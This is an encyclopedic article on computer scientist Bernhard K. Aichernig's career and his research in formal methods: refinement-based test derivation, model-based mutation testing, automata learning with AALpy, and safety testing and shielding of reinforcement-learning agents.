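# Bernhard K. Aichernig: career and research in formal methods

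## Career in Graz, Macao and Linz

Bernhard K. Aichernig is an Austrian computer scientist who works on formal methods and software testing. Since 1 April 2025 he has been full professor of Formal Methods at Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU), where he heads the Institute for Formal Models and Verification. He spent most of his earlier career at Graz University of Technology (TU Graz), where he also earned all his degrees. His *CV* (Aichernig, 2025) lists more than 140 scientific publications. Much of this work is on generating tests from a mathematical model of a system, or learning such a model by watching the system run. More recently he has turned to checking code that language models write.

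### Formal methods, proof and testing

Aichernig (2012), in *Habilitation*, defines formal methods as mathematically based techniques for specifying, building and checking software and hardware. A specification is a precise statement of what a system may and must do. For a lift, it might require the doors to stay shut while the cabin moves, without fixing which of two waiting floors the cabin serves first. Refinement is the relation between an abstract description and a more concrete one that allows no behaviour the abstract one forbids. A controller that always picks the nearer floor refines the lift specification because either floor is allowed, but one that opens the doors a second before the cabin stops does not, because the doors must stay shut until then.

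A proof of correctness, which researchers call verification, shows mathematically that every possible run of a program satisfies its specification, given certain assumptions about the hardware and the surroundings. Testing, which they call falsification, runs the real system on one chosen input at a time and compares the result with the specification. One failed test refutes correctness, but even a thousand passed tests do not show what happens on untested inputs.

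Testers need specifications as much as provers do. In *Semantics? Yes tester, you need it!*, Aichernig (2009) recalled an industrial project in which his team could not interpret one of the requirements. The requirements manager forwarded the question to the customer and the developers, who gave contradictory answers. The developers were building a system that the customer would have considered wrong, and two testers with the same disagreement would have given opposite verdicts on the same product. Aichernig proposed writing requirements in a notation with a mathematically defined meaning, and he advised anyone looking to buy a testing tool to ask the vendor for proofs in the tool's notation. He conceded that no notation prevents every misunderstanding and that the meaning will seem obvious most of the time, but he argued that the rare occasions when it is not obvious justify the extra effort.

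### Graz and Macao

Aichernig holds a Diplom-Ingenieur, the Austrian master's-level engineering degree, and a doctorate from TU Graz. His doctoral thesis of January 2001, *Systematic Black-Box Testing of Computer-Based Systems through Formal Abstraction Techniques*, deals with testing systems without looking at their code. Peter Lucas supervised it.

Lucas belonged to the first generation of the field. Aichernig, Fröhlich and Kerschbaumer (2001), in *Formal Aspects of Software Engineering*, described his career when he retired from his Graz chair. Lucas did the systems programming for the Mailüfterl, an early Viennese computer, and then joined the IBM laboratory in Vienna. The best-known result of his years there was the formal definition of PL/I, a mathematical account of what programs in that language mean. After a long period at IBM's research centres in the United States, he came to Graz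 in 1993, and from 1994 he chaired the association Formal Methods Europe. Aichernig's demand that testers use notations with a defined meaning has an obvious precedent in Lucas's work. From 1998 to 2001, Aichernig helped to run a first-year programming course that began with the functional language SML and switched to Java after half a year. He still defended this order in 2009 because it lets beginners concentrate on the problem before they have to think about the machine.

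From 2002 to 2006 he worked in Macao at the United Nations University's International Institute for Software Technology (UNU-IIST). He was a Research Fellow, which his CV calls a "faculty position". The institute combined research on formal methods with training for developing countries, and Aichernig did both. He taught week-long courses in Lagos in November 2002, in Dakar in November 2003 and in Lanzhou, China, in December 2003. His students were postgraduates, typically young assistant professors. His director for part of this time was Zhou Chaochen. Aichernig (2011) notes in *Industry Day at QSIC 2012* that Zhou invented the Duration Calculus, a logic for reasoning about real-time systems. Another colleague, He Jifeng, had developed a theory of programming with Tony Hoare, and Aichernig later built his own theory of testing on it.

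The institute had marked its tenth anniversary with a colloquium in Lisbon in March 2002, and Aichernig edited the resulting volume with the British computer scientist Tom Maibaum. In their *Preface*, Aichernig and Maibaum (2003) write that early advocates of formal methods had dismissed any non-formal way of building software, but that two or three decades later many of their successors doubted whether ordinary programmers should apply formal methods directly. These successors saw formal methods instead as the theory underlying software engineering, similar to the theories underlying other branches of engineering.

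Aichernig joined the board of Formal Methods Europe in 2004, while in Macao, and served until 2016. The association organises the Formal Methods symposia, the field's main conference series. After returning to Graz in 2006, he took part in several European research projects. One was MBAT, which began in November 2011 with 41 partners. He managed TU Graz's share of the project and collaborated with the vehicle-technology company AVL and the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT).

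### Habilitation and rank

In 2012 Aichernig completed his habilitation, the highest academic qualification in Austria and several other European countries. According to TU Graz (2024), it authorises research-led teaching, and its most important privilege is the right to supervise and assess doctoral theses independently. Under Austria's *Federal Act on the Organisation of Universities and their Studies* (2002), candidates need a record of teaching and a thesis with new scientific insights. At least two experts, including at least one from outside the university, assess the thesis, and a committee then decides.

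Aichernig submitted his habilitation thesis, *Model-Based Mutation Testing: Theory and Application*, in January 2012 and completed the habilitation on 18 September with a 45-minute public talk and a defence. The thesis consists of selected papers and a survey chapter, a form TU Graz calls cumulative. Aichernig explained at the time that the qualification entitles him to lecture on any topic in formal methods and in practical computer science, which includes software engineering and programming languages.

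A habilitation does not bring a job or change an existing contract, so its date does not show when he was promoted. He was an *außerordentlicher* professor by April 2014, when the rank appeared beside his name on the title page of a dissertation he had supervised, Jöbstl's *Model-Based Mutation Testing with Constraint and SMT Solvers* (2014). He translates the rank as "tenured associate professor".

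His research group in Graz covered the whole course of software development, from requirements to reverse engineering. TU Graz's *Group Aichernig* sorts the work into specification and design, falsification, and verification, with model learning under falsification, next to testing. His three bachelor's courses were large, with 287, 266 and 204 students in 2022. *Activities in 2024* (Aichernig, 2024) lists him as Dean of Studies of the Faculty of Computer Science and as a member of the steering board of TAP, a conference that brings together research on tests and proofs.

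### The Dependable Embedded Systems Lab

In January 2020 TU Graz and Silicon Austria Labs founded the Dependable Embedded Systems Lab (DES Lab). The Austrian state, three provinces and industry jointly finance Silicon Austria Labs, a research centre for electronics. An embedded system is a small computer built into another object, such as one of the processors that work together when a driver brakes. TU Graz's *Dependable Embedded Systems Lab (DES Lab)*, a job notice from 2020, uses "dependability" to cover the safety, security, timing and maintainability that let people trust a system to keep working.

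The founders saw two developments that made dependability harder to achieve. Devices were being connected into larger systems whose behaviour is difficult to predict, and more and more of them contained software that learns and adapts, whose quality Aichernig considered hard to guarantee. He proposed addressing the first problem with precise abstraction, so that engineers can specify and verify a system part by part, and the second with development methods that themselves use AI. He argued in Silicon Austria Labs' launch announcement that a lack of dependability was holding back the spread of AI and networked systems. The two partners planned to fund this lab and a sister lab for electromagnetic compatibility with about 1.5 million euros each over four years.

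Aichernig's descriptions of his own role vary. His CV of December 2022 states that he has led the lab since 2020, while his list of activities for the same year gives his role as "Co-Head" and the list for 2024 gives it as "Co-Manager". The last two are more exact, because the lab had one head from each partner. The launch announcement names Andreas Windisch of Silicon Austria Labs alongside him, but Baustädter (2020), in *Electronics Based Systems*, names Andreas Rechberger, also of Silicon Austria Labs.

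Silicon Austria Labs' *Projects* describes three research tracks, the first of which aimed at software without bugs. Developers would write the requirements and their assumptions about the environment into an abstract specification, then refine it in several steps into a detailed design. At each step they would verify that the new design preserved the properties of the previous one, either by theorem proving or by model checking, which exhaustively searches the states a model can reach. The plan extended this approach to properties that describe how well a system does its job, such as security and maintainability.

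The plan did not include proving the final code correct, because the method had to scale and be usable in practice. Instead, the lab would generate tests from the verified models, use diagnosis to locate the faults those tests found, and add shields, components that block actions at runtime if they would violate an essential property. The "zero-bug" aim was therefore more modest than it sounds. Aichernig made a similarly limited claim in an interview with Kröpfl (2020) for *Trust me!*, saying that it is possible to prove that software "fulfils certain properties" and then to guarantee them. Such a guarantee covers only the properties someone has specified. He added that the public should not accept the usual absence of guarantees, least of all for software in cars, and called for minimum standards for software like those in environmental protection.

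The second track, on AI, had two directions. Formal methods for AI (FM4AI) means using logic and mathematics to test, verify or restrain a system that contains machine learning. The lab's main example was reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. The agent must sometimes try random actions to discover better ones, but in a safety-critical setting a single random action can be disastrous. Even without random actions, the agent can reach a state that looks harmless but makes an accident unavoidable a few steps later, and it often does not know the probabilities with which one state follows another. The lab planned to combine more robust learning with mechanisms that protect against unintended behaviour at run time.

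AI for formal methods, or AI4FM, does the reverse and uses learning to produce the models that formal methods need. Engineers often have no usable model of a system, or only a black box they cannot look inside. An automata learning algorithm feeds such a system inputs, observes the outputs and infers a state machine, which other tools can verify. Both approaches apply when the black box is itself a neural network. Aichernig told Baustädter that looking inside such a network shows "basically just a bunch of numbers", and compared his group's alternative to an oral exam in which the examiner chooses each new question based on the previous answers.

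The third track concerned the robustness of neural networks and made little use of formal methods. It focused mainly on low-power chips that run networks with analogue circuits or with short electrical pulses, as the brain does. Their results can vary with temperature or from one device to the next, and the researchers studied whether training could make a network less sensitive to these errors and to distorted or deliberately misleading inputs.

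### Linz

JKU advertised its chair in formal methods in December 2023. Armin Biere, a specialist in programs that solve large logical formulas, had created the institute that came with it. The advertisement, Seidl's *Full Professorship in Formal Methods at the Johannes Kepler University Linz* (2023), asked for candidates in a wide range of fields, including model-based testing and the formal analysis of AI, both of which Aichernig had worked on in Graz. He took up the post on 1 April 2025. In *New Position at JKU* (2025), he looked back on more than 27 years at TU Graz, interrupted only by his four years in Macao. Lucas, his doctoral supervisor, had been an honorary professor in Linz from 1987.

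The institute teaches courses on formal models, model checking and debugging. In June 2025 Aichernig was recruiting two doctoral students for a new research group. According to the notice, *Two Open PhD Positions as Graduate Teaching Assistant* (2025), he is also a key researcher in Bilateral AI, a Cluster of Excellence of the Austrian Science Fund. JKU leads the cluster under the machine-learning researcher Sepp Hochreiter, with TU Graz and four other Austrian institutions as partners. It runs from 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2029 and, according to JKU's *AI Made in Austria*, has 46 key researchers and 33 million euros in funding over the five years.

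The cluster's purpose is to combine symbolic AI, which works with explicit logical rules, with sub-symbolic AI, which learns from data. Hochreiter complains that current systems do well at the tasks they were built for but fail once conditions change slightly. He hopes the combination will handle unexpected situations better. Aichernig was already familiar with this pairing because his learning algorithms extract state machines from data. These state machines are symbolic models, so they can be analysed logically in the same way as a specification written by hand.

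## Deriving tests from specifications and deliberate faults

Aichernig's theory of testing grew out of two projects on voice communication for air-traffic control. In both, supervised students wrote an executable specification of the system and ran the existing system tests on it. The first project uncovered 64 problems in the requirements documents, and the tests covered only 80 per cent of the specification. In the second, the tests covered the whole specification, but about a quarter of the 65 tests were wrong. Neither project took more than 14 person-weeks. In *Test-Design through Abstraction*, Aichernig (2001) considered the effort justified, but noticed that inexperienced users filled specifications with design details when they had to make them executable. He therefore looked for a way to calculate tests from specifications that need not be executable, and for a criterion for deciding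 whether such tests are correct.

### Tests as abstractions

His answer was that a test case is itself a specification, and a very abstract one. The test "for input 3, return 9" fixes a program's behaviour for one input and leaves every other input open. A specification of squaring fixes the behaviour for all inputs, so it refines the test. A correct squaring program refines the specification in turn. If T is the test, S the specification, P the program and ⊑ means "is refined by", then

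T ⊑ S ⊑ P.

A programmer works from S towards P. A test designer works from S back towards T, which Aichernig calls abstraction.

To make this exact, he used the refinement calculus of Back and von Wright, a mathematical theory for turning specifications into programs through steps that preserve correctness. The calculus treats both specifications and programs as contracts between a user and a system. For a contract C and a desired outcome q, C.q is the set of starting states from which the user can be sure of reaching q. A contract C′ refines C if C.q ⊆ C′.q for every q, so that C′ guarantees everything C guarantees. A test with input i and output o is the contract {x = i}; [y := y′ | y′ = o]. The part in braces requires the user to supply input i, and for any other input the contract guarantees nothing.

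Since tests are also contracts, the rules of the calculus can be applied in reverse to derive them. The basic rule restricts the permitted inputs to a single value and may also loosen the requirement on the output, for instance when the tester can observe only some of the variables.

When a specification permits several outputs for an input, a correct test must accept all of them. Suppose a program may return either x or x+1. For input 3, the test must accept both 3 and 4. A test that accepts only 3 is stricter than the specification, so it is not an abstraction of the specification, and a correct program that returns 4 would fail it.

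Aichernig found that a popular way of choosing tests could violate this requirement. Testers split a specification into cases and take one test from each. If the cases overlap, two tests can require different outputs for the same input, and at least one will report a false error. He noticed this while proving his own version of the technique correct, and added the condition that the input ranges must not overlap.

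The approach extends to interactive systems, where a test is a sequence of user actions and responses. Aichernig's rules join two steps if the first is certain to leave the system in a state where the second is possible. Testers can then build sequences as they need them, whereas the usual method first constructed a complete state machine, whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables.

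### Which mutants a test can expose

Mutation testing began in the 1970s as a way of grading tests. Testers make many copies of a program, each with one small deliberate fault, and count how many of these mutants fail at least one test. Aichernig instead put the faults into the specification and calculated a test for each one. Under his 2001 rule, the test must be an abstraction of the original specification but not of the mutated one.

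Some mutants have no such test. The earlier specification allows x or x+1, so it allows every result of a mutant that always returns x+1. This mutant therefore refines the original, and no correct test can fail it. A mutant that returns x+2 does not refine the original. Given 3, it returns 5, and the test that accepts only 3 and 4 exposes it.

Aichernig generalised this in a 2003 paper on mutation testing in the refinement calculus. He summarised the result for a summer school in *Model-based Mutation Testing* (2018), explaining that a test that separates the mutant from the original exists exactly when the mutant does not refine the original. To find such a test, one therefore looks for a case where refinement fails.

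His work with He Jifeng, published in 2009, gave that search a form that software can handle. They used Unifying Theories of Programming, He and Hoare's framework, in which a program is a logical formula relating the state before it runs, s, to the state afterwards, s′. The mutant refines the model if Mutant(s, s′) implies Model(s, s′) for every pair of states. To find a test, a program called a constraint solver looks for a pair that satisfies

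Mutant(s, s′) ∧ ¬Model(s, s′),

that is, something the mutant does and the model forbids. With r for the result, the x+2 mutant gives r = x+2 ∧ r ≠ x ∧ r ≠ x+1. The solver can answer x = 3, r = 5. It supplies the input, and the original model supplies the acceptable outputs. For the x+1 mutant the formula contradicts itself, so the solver reports that there is no solution.

Aichernig illustrated the advantage over ordinary test selection with a program that classifies triangles by their sides. In the line that recognises equilateral triangles, he changed "a equals b" to "a is at least b". Eight tests that satisfied MC/DC, a coverage criterion standard in avionics, missed the fault. The solver found it with sides 3, 2 and 2, which the mutant classifies as equilateral. He also cited a bug in the binary search of Java's standard library that went unnoticed for nine years. The algorithm had been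 proved correct, but the proof relied on integers having no size limit, and tests can meet the usual coverage criteria without including the enormous array that triggers the bug. He advised choosing tests based on possible faults instead of the structure of the code.

### MoMuT::UML

Whether two programs behave identically is undecidable in general, which is one reason to compare models instead. MoMuT::UML compares state machines in the Unified Modelling Language (UML), a widely used graphical notation. TU Graz and AIT began developing it in the European project MOGENTES, which ran from 2008 to 2011. In *Killing Bugs in a Black Box with Model-based Mutation Testing* (2016), Aichernig dates his collaboration with AIT to 2008 and with AVL to 2011. TU Graz and AIT went on to build MoMuT tools for other kinds of model, including models with clocks. They applied the UML version to a car alarm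 from Ford, a railway interlocking system from Thales and a measurement device from AVL.

Such systems keep exchanging events with their surroundings instead of finishing with a single result, so the tool uses a different criterion for correctness, Jan Tretmans's input-output conformance (ioco). A system conforms to a model if, after every sequence of events the model describes, it produces only outputs that the model allows at that point. Silence counts as an output. The comparison excludes inputs that the model does not specify, so engineers can test a system after modelling only part of it.

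An internal fault may take a while to become visible. One of Aichernig's examples is a buffer with five places and a hidden counter. The test that exposes a faulty counter has to fill the buffer, remove one item and fill it again, a sequence of twelve events. A search for such sequences that compares only visible events is slow. Jöbstl made it faster by dividing the work, and her version of the tool handles each mutant in four steps:

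1. It runs the existing tests on the mutant and moves on if one of them fails.
2. Otherwise it looks for a reachable state in which the mutant can take a step that the original cannot. This is the refinement check, and it includes internal variables.
3. From there it explores a few more steps to see whether the difference leads to a forbidden output.
4. If so, the path from the start to that output becomes a new test.

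On an early model of the AVL device with 1,185 mutants, the combined search took about 16 hours, against 33 for an ioco search alone, even though it explored up to 20 steps and the ioco search only 10. The combined search wrongly classified 1.2 per cent of the mutants as harmless, but tests generated for other mutants detected all of those misclassified.

Jöbstl's tests also had the old problem of handling several permitted outputs. The car alarm's model lets the lights and the siren start in either order, but each test followed only one. When an implementation used the other order, the test ended as "inconclusive" and could no longer find faults. She had to reorder the tests by hand. An earlier version of the tool avoided this with tests that branch wherever the model permits more than one output.

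The number of states sets a harder limit, because every additional variable multiplies it. The final AVL model had 87 variables and about 2.7 × 10^36 conceivable states. Most of these may be unreachable, but even for the earlier, smaller model, a server with 30 gigabytes of memory needed four days to explore everything within 25 steps. It found 850,000 states, and there were more beyond that depth. The tool therefore stops at a fixed depth, so a mutant that survives may be harmless or may have a fault that only shows after more steps.

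### The AVL particle counter

Aichernig, Auer and colleagues (2014) carried out the most thorough industrial trial, reported in *Model-Based Mutation Testing of an Industrial Measurement Device*. They tested the control logic of AVL's 489 Particle Counter, which measures the concentration of particles in vehicle exhaust. They ran the tests on a simulation that AVL used in virtual test beds and that had the same interface as the real device.

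AIT built the UML model, asking AVL many questions in the process. The model had 19 states and 39 transitions, divided into three parallel parts that tracked what the device was doing, whether it was busy, and whether it was under manual or remote control. One generated test puts the device on standby, waits up to 30 seconds for it to report that it is ready, starts a normal measurement, switches to a cumulative one and returns the device to standby, checking every message.

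MoMuT::UML made 3,103 mutants of the model. The team compared three sets of tests: one derived from the mutants, one random, and one that began with 20 random tests and used mutants to fill the gaps. They ran each set on the ordinary simulation and on simulations with deliberate faults. Jöbstl gives the figures for generating the tests, and Burghard's *Model-based Testing of Measurement Devices Using a Domain-specific Modelling Language* (2018) gives those for running them.

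| Test set | Tests | Time to generate | Model mutants not caught | Faulty simulations caught | Time to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation-based | 67 | 44.1 hours | 552 | 75% | 29 minutes |
| Random | 238 | 1.7 hours | 930 | 62.5% | 96 minutes |
| Combined | 57 | 67.6 hours | 683 | 81.25% | 29 minutes |

The tests found several genuine bugs in the ordinary simulation. While busy, it made two changes that the rules forbid, from pause to standby and from normal to cumulative measurement. It also ignored commands that arrived in quick succession and reported no error, and the client program for remote control lost error messages. These bugs mattered to AVL because it used simulated devices for integration and regression testing, but they are not evidence that the physical counter had the same faults.

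Generating the mutation-based and combined test sets took 21 parallel processes each, on a machine with 190 gigabytes of memory, far beyond AVL's standard equipment. The random set needed a single process. Their times are not directly comparable, because the searches went to different depths. In the mutation-based run, the tool spent 60 per cent of its time on the 18 per cent of mutants for which it never found a test, and only 5 per cent producing new tests. Aichernig, Brandl and colleagues (2015) call the method "computationally expensive" in *MoMuT::UML*. Burghard considered the wait acceptable, since the tool could work unattended over a weekend and AVL would not need to run it often.

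Random testing did rather well for 1.7 hours, but mutation testing caught further faults and took less time. The combined set looks like the best choice. This fits the advice in *Killing strategies for model-based mutation testing* (Aichernig, Brandl and colleagues, 2015) to let undirected random tests, which need little computation, do part of the job before the computationally intensive search begins.

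### Artificial faults and handmade models

Model-based mutation testing assumes that tests that reveal artificial errors also reveal real ones. Fellner (2021) calls this a key assumption in *Starkes modellbasiertes Mutationstesten*, a dissertation on making the method scale. An obvious objection is that real mistakes may look nothing like a swapped operator or a misdirected transition. Burghard, whose thesis Aichernig supervised, gives the standard reply, which goes back to DeMillo and colleagues in the 1970s. Competent programmers write nearly correct programs, so most of their faults are small. Tests sensitive enough to catch every small fault will usually catch larger ones too, which is known as the coupling effect. Burghard cites experimental support for this effect and a proof for the special case of Boolean formulas.

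The Graz experiments only partly support the reply. The tests found bugs that nobody had planted. However, the mutation-based set caught more model mutants than the combined set but fewer faulty simulations, so catching more mutants did not mean catching more faulty simulations. The difference in faulty simulations caught was small, one in sixteen.

Jöbstl ran tests on 38 faulty implementations of the car alarm. Six of them escaped even a test set that covered every detectable mutant of the model, though a random test caught one of the six. She concluded that the tool's range of artificial faults was too limited. The coupling effect can help only if the small faults are varied enough.

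The other objection is that somebody has to write the model. AVL had no suitable one, so the modellers reconstructed the counter's behaviour from its documentation. Burghard describes the work as tedious and error-prone. They produced a first version quickly, but it was wrong in several unusual situations, and each discrepancy took hours to investigate. The finished model was correct but hard to read. AVL's test engineers, who had little or no experience with UML, rejected this way of modelling even though the tests worked.

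Burghard replies that some of this work is unavoidable. If testers extract the model from the system, or generate both from one source, they test the system against itself and its mistakes become the expected results. An independent model provides a second check. Writing it also taught the modellers how the device was supposed to behave, much as the air-traffic projects had revealed gaps in the requirements. The notation could change, however. With AVL's engineers, Burghard developed a small textual language for measurement devices that proved easy to learn, and connected it to the existing test generator. In his case study on the same particle counter, the new method performed at least as well as the UML version.

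Aichernig later tried to avoid this manual work through automata learning. His *Conference Papers* lists a 2019 study, written with Burghard and AVL's Robert Korošec, that applied this approach to an industrial measurement device. A learned model reproduces the device's faults as well as its correct behavior, so testers still need something independent to compare it with.

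## Learning automata and using them to test AI agents

Few systems come with a model that testers can use, so testers can use automata learning to get one instead of writing it by hand. TU Graz's *Publications of Group Aichernig* shows that Aichernig worked on automata learning from 2016, often with his colleague Martin Tappler. They began with network protocols and later moved on to agents that learn by trial and error.

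### The L* loop

Many of the group's algorithms descend from L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* runs chosen input sequences on the system and records the outputs in a table. It treats two sequences as leading to the same state if every continuation tried so far produces the same outputs after both. It then builds a state machine, called the hypothesis, from the table. The next step is to check whether the hypothesis behaves exactly like the system. If it does not, the check must supply a counterexample, an input sequence on which the two differ. L* adds the counterexample to the table and starts another round.

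A button might output "on", "off", "on", "off" for its first four presses and then jam, giving no output from the fifth press on. The first press gives "on" and the second "off", so the state after one press must differ from the starting state. The third and fourth presses repeat the pattern, so the state after two presses looks the same as the starting state. L* therefore constructs a two-state machine that alternates forever, which matches the button on every test of up to four presses.

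Five presses are a counterexample, because the machine predicts "on" for the fifth but the button is silent. L* can now separate the start from the state after two presses, because three more presses give on, off, on from the start and on, off, silence from the later state. L* ends with the correct machine, which has five states.

Angluin assumed a teacher who knows the system and can supply counterexamples. A black box has no such teacher, so testers can only run tests to look for differences between the learned model and the system. If the button jammed at the 101st press, L* would stop at two states unless somebody tried a sequence that long. Kruger, Junges and Rot note in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) that for any finite set of tests, some wrong machine passes them all.

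Guaranteeing that tests expose every wrong hypothesis requires an assumption about the system's size. A *k*-complete set of tests provides this guarantee if the system has at most *k* more states than the hypothesis. The button needs *k* = 3. The classic method tries every sequence of *k* inputs from every state. This takes few tests with one input, but ten inputs give 1,000 sequences of length three. According to Kruger and colleagues, such tests account for most of the interaction with the system, and a day is often too short to learn a complete model of a large real system. They save effort by using what engineers already know about errors. For example, a network server that has closed a connection answers every further message with an error, so tests can stop there. Limited knowledge of this kind made learning about ten times faster, and fuller knowledge sped it up by several orders of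 magnitude.

In work published in 2017 and 2019, Aichernig and Tappler looked for better tests instead. They generated many tests by mixing random inputs with direct routes to randomly chosen transitions of the hypothesis, and used mutants to choose which to run. Aichernig's earlier mutants came from a handmade model, but these are altered copies of the hypothesis, so each one is another machine that the system might be. For the button, one useful mutant would enter a new state after the fourth press. Distinguishing it from the original hypothesis takes a test of at least five presses, which also finds the jam.

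### Systems with random behaviour

L* requires a system to give the same outputs whenever it receives the same inputs. A faulty coffee machine might not do this, delivering coffee eight times out of ten and otherwise resetting itself. One can model such a machine as a Markov decision process (MDP), a state machine in which each action leads to the next state with given probabilities. Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues (2019) adapted L* to learn both the states and the probabilities of MDPs in *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)*.

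Their version repeats input sequences and counts the outputs. It then has to decide whether two sequences lead to different states or whether their counts differ by chance. Suppose an output follows one sequence with frequency p₁ in n₁ trials and the other with frequency p₂ in n₂ trials. The algorithm separates the states if, for some output,

|p₁ − p₂| > (√(1/n₁) + √(1/n₂)) · √(½ ln(2/α)).

The experiments used α = 0.05. With 100 trials of each sequence, the frequencies must differ by more than 0.27, and with 10,000 trials by more than 0.027. Small differences in probability therefore take many trials to detect.

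Tappler and colleagues compared their algorithm with IoAlergia, which learns MDPs from existing recordings and cannot request new ones. They took systems whose true models they knew, treated them as black boxes and gave both algorithms about the same amount of data. In one experiment, a robot crossed a grid of sand, mud, grass and concrete, sometimes slipping onto a neighbouring tile. The new algorithm found all 35 states of the true model, and IoAlergia found 21. The robot's maximum probability of reaching its goal within 11 steps was 0.962. The new algorithm's model gave 0.965, and IoAlergia's gave 0.231.

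The new algorithm needed more time to achieve its accuracy. For a simulated slot machine with 109 states, it used 7.5 million runs and about five hours of computation, while IoAlergia took less than nine minutes. On a real system that took 20 milliseconds per run, collecting the data would add about 42 hours. Tappler and colleagues proved that the learned model converges to the correct one as the data grow without limit, but the proof guarantees nothing about a model learned from any particular finite sample.

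### AALpy and learning from recordings

In 2021, the group introduced AALpy, an open-source Python library of its algorithms. The Dependable Embedded Systems Lab hosts the library. Kruger and colleagues name AALpy and LearnLib as libraries that implement the common algorithms. Other researchers have used AALpy to study communication protocols and neural networks, detect anomalies, and reconstruct business processes from logs.

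AALpy concentrated on active learning, in which the algorithm chooses the inputs. This can't be done when engineers have only a log, or safely when experimenting on the running system would be dangerous. In *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, von Berg and Aichernig (2025) added a general method for learning from recordings by merging states. The method first arranges the recordings in a tree, with one state for each distinct beginning of a recorded sequence. It then works outwards from the root, merging each state with an already accepted state if the two are compatible and otherwise accepting it as new.

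A log of the button's first four presses gives a chain of five states. The second state cannot merge with the first, because one outputs "off" and the other "on". The third can merge with the first, and merging the rest of the chain then gives the same two-state machine as before. This time no test can correct the mistake, because only the log is available.

Users of the library mainly have to define when two states are compatible and which merge to prefer, so some published algorithms take only a few lines of code. For a deterministic system, compatible states must never give different outputs to the same inputs. IoAlergia, which AALpy also includes, counts how often each branch of the tree occurs and merges states whose later outputs do not differ significantly.

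Besides the measurement device of 2019, the Graz researchers applied learning to servers for MQTT, a messaging protocol for connected devices, in 2017 and 2021, and to Bluetooth devices from 2021. A learned model reproduces the system's faults, but comparing models of several products that follow the same standard can help reveal these faults. If the models differ where the standard leaves no choice, at least one product is wrong. Andrea Pferscher and Aichernig used learned models of Bluetooth Low Energy devices for fingerprinting, which identifies a device by its behaviour, and for fuzzing, which sends a system unusual or malformed inputs. With a model, the tester can bring the device to a particular state before sending such an input.

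### Learned models as an agent's memory

Reinforcement learning (RL) usually treats the agent's environment as an MDP, so the group's algorithms could learn models of such environments too. Q-learning, a basic RL method, keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each state. The table is of little use if the agent cannot tell which state it is in. In a test world called Office World, the agent sees only its room number, although each room has nine positions and the best move depends on the position.

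Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability Guided by Learned Environment Models*, used a learned MDP as the agent's memory. Aichernig was a co-author. Training proceeds in a cycle:

1. The agent acts for a number of episodes while the program records its actions and observations.
2. IoAlergia learns an MDP from all recordings so far.
3. The program replays the old episodes to fill in a new table, which has an entry for each combination of room number and MDP state.
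4. The agent continues with the new table, and the program follows each of its steps in the MDP to work out the current state.

After a set number of episodes, the program stops updating the MDP and only improves the table. In Office World, the finished table gave left as the move in some parts of the first room and up in another part. A table based on room numbers alone could not give different moves within one room.

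The researchers compared the method with six deep RL methods, which use neural networks. Three of these received the last five observations, and the other three used recurrent networks, which have memory. Each method had up to 30,000 training episodes. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal, with training episodes in brackets.

| Test world | Optimal | With learned MDP | Best deep RL method |
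|---|---|---|---|
| Office World | 12 | 12 (3,000) | 12 (1,000) |
| Confusing Office World | 12 | 18 (16,000) | no solution |
| Gravity Domain | 18 | 18 (2,000) | 75 (30,000) |
| Thin Maze | 20 | 32 (27,000) | no solution |

In Confusing Office World, rooms in opposite corners look identical but require opposite moves. In Gravity Domain, gravity pulls the agent down half the time until the agent reaches a switch. The deep RL agents kept moving up and reached the goal in only half of the test episodes, while the agent with the learned MDP went to the switch first.

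These environments are small and have few possible observations, and in most of them an agent does poorly without the right kind of memory. Muškardin and colleagues also reported each method's best training run, so the figures show what the methods can achieve but not how reliably. The learned model can require a lot of data, as it did in Thin Maze, where the agent perceives only walls and the goal.

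### Continuous environments

Most control tasks involve positions and speeds, which hardly ever repeat exactly. In Lunar Lander, a standard test in which an agent lands a spacecraft, eight numbers describe each state. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) began with 2,500 recorded episodes containing about 560,000 states, all different. Applying automata learning directly to these states would have produced a model just as large.

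The researchers, again including Aichernig, first reduced the eight numbers to fewer features and grouped similar states into 512 clusters. IoAlergia then learned an MDP from the sequence of clusters and actions. A model checker calculated which action in each state gave the best chance of landing. The program used these actions in 50 new episodes, added the results to the data and learned a better MDP. After 25 rounds the model had about 1,100 states.

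An agent that followed this model, which used features chosen by hand, landed in 81 per cent of episodes and collected more reward than two of the three deep RL agents in the comparison. When it failed to land, it hovered near the landing area and did not crash. With automatically chosen features, the agent landed in only 35 per cent of episodes. In Mountain Car, where an agent has to drive an underpowered car up a hill, an agent that followed a model with 363 states drove slightly worse than the deep RL agent that had supplied the recordings, with an average reward of −136 against −110.

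Tappler and colleagues wanted a compact model that could help people judge a deep RL agent's decisions, not a replacement for deep RL. For any state and action in the model, a model checker can calculate the probability of completing the task, so a tester can see how much worse the agent's choice is than the best one. However, because the starting data came from trained agents, the model may contain little about the states that competent agents rarely enter, which are often the ones a safety tester cares about.

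### Testing and repairing agents

Testers can deliberately steer an agent into such states. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Tappler, Filip Cano Córdoba, Aichernig and Bettina Könighofer tested agents that had learned to play the video game Super Mario Bros. They started some tests close to danger to check whether the agent could escape, and others from a wide variety of states to check whether it performed well. Tappler and Aichernig followed this in 2023 with differential safety testing based on automata learning. Differential testing runs several systems in the same situations and looks for differences, so it can reveal a weakness even when nobody has specified the correct action.

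*Learning from the Test* (2026) continues this approach with Delta, a tool that looks for crashes and for cases where an agent completes its task less well than it could. Delta needs only the states, actions and rewards that occur during testing, not access to the agent's network or knowledge of how the environment works. It assumes that both the agent and the environment are deterministic, whereas the Graz group's MDPs allow for chance.

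To fix a fault in a neural network, developers usually have to retrain it, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. At the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), Tappler, Pferscher, Aichernig and Könighofer presented a method that uses fuzz-testing data to learn and repair deep RL policies, the rules by which agents choose their actions. Tests that expose a failure are useful for this because they also provide examples of situations where the agent needs more training.

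### Shields from learned models

A shield can protect an agent that still has faults, but it needs a model of the environment to predict which actions are dangerous, and such a model is often missing. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), Tappler, Pranger, Könighofer, Edi Muškardin, Roderick Bloem and Kim Larsen used AALpy to learn the model from the agent's own experience. Aichernig was not involved in the paper.

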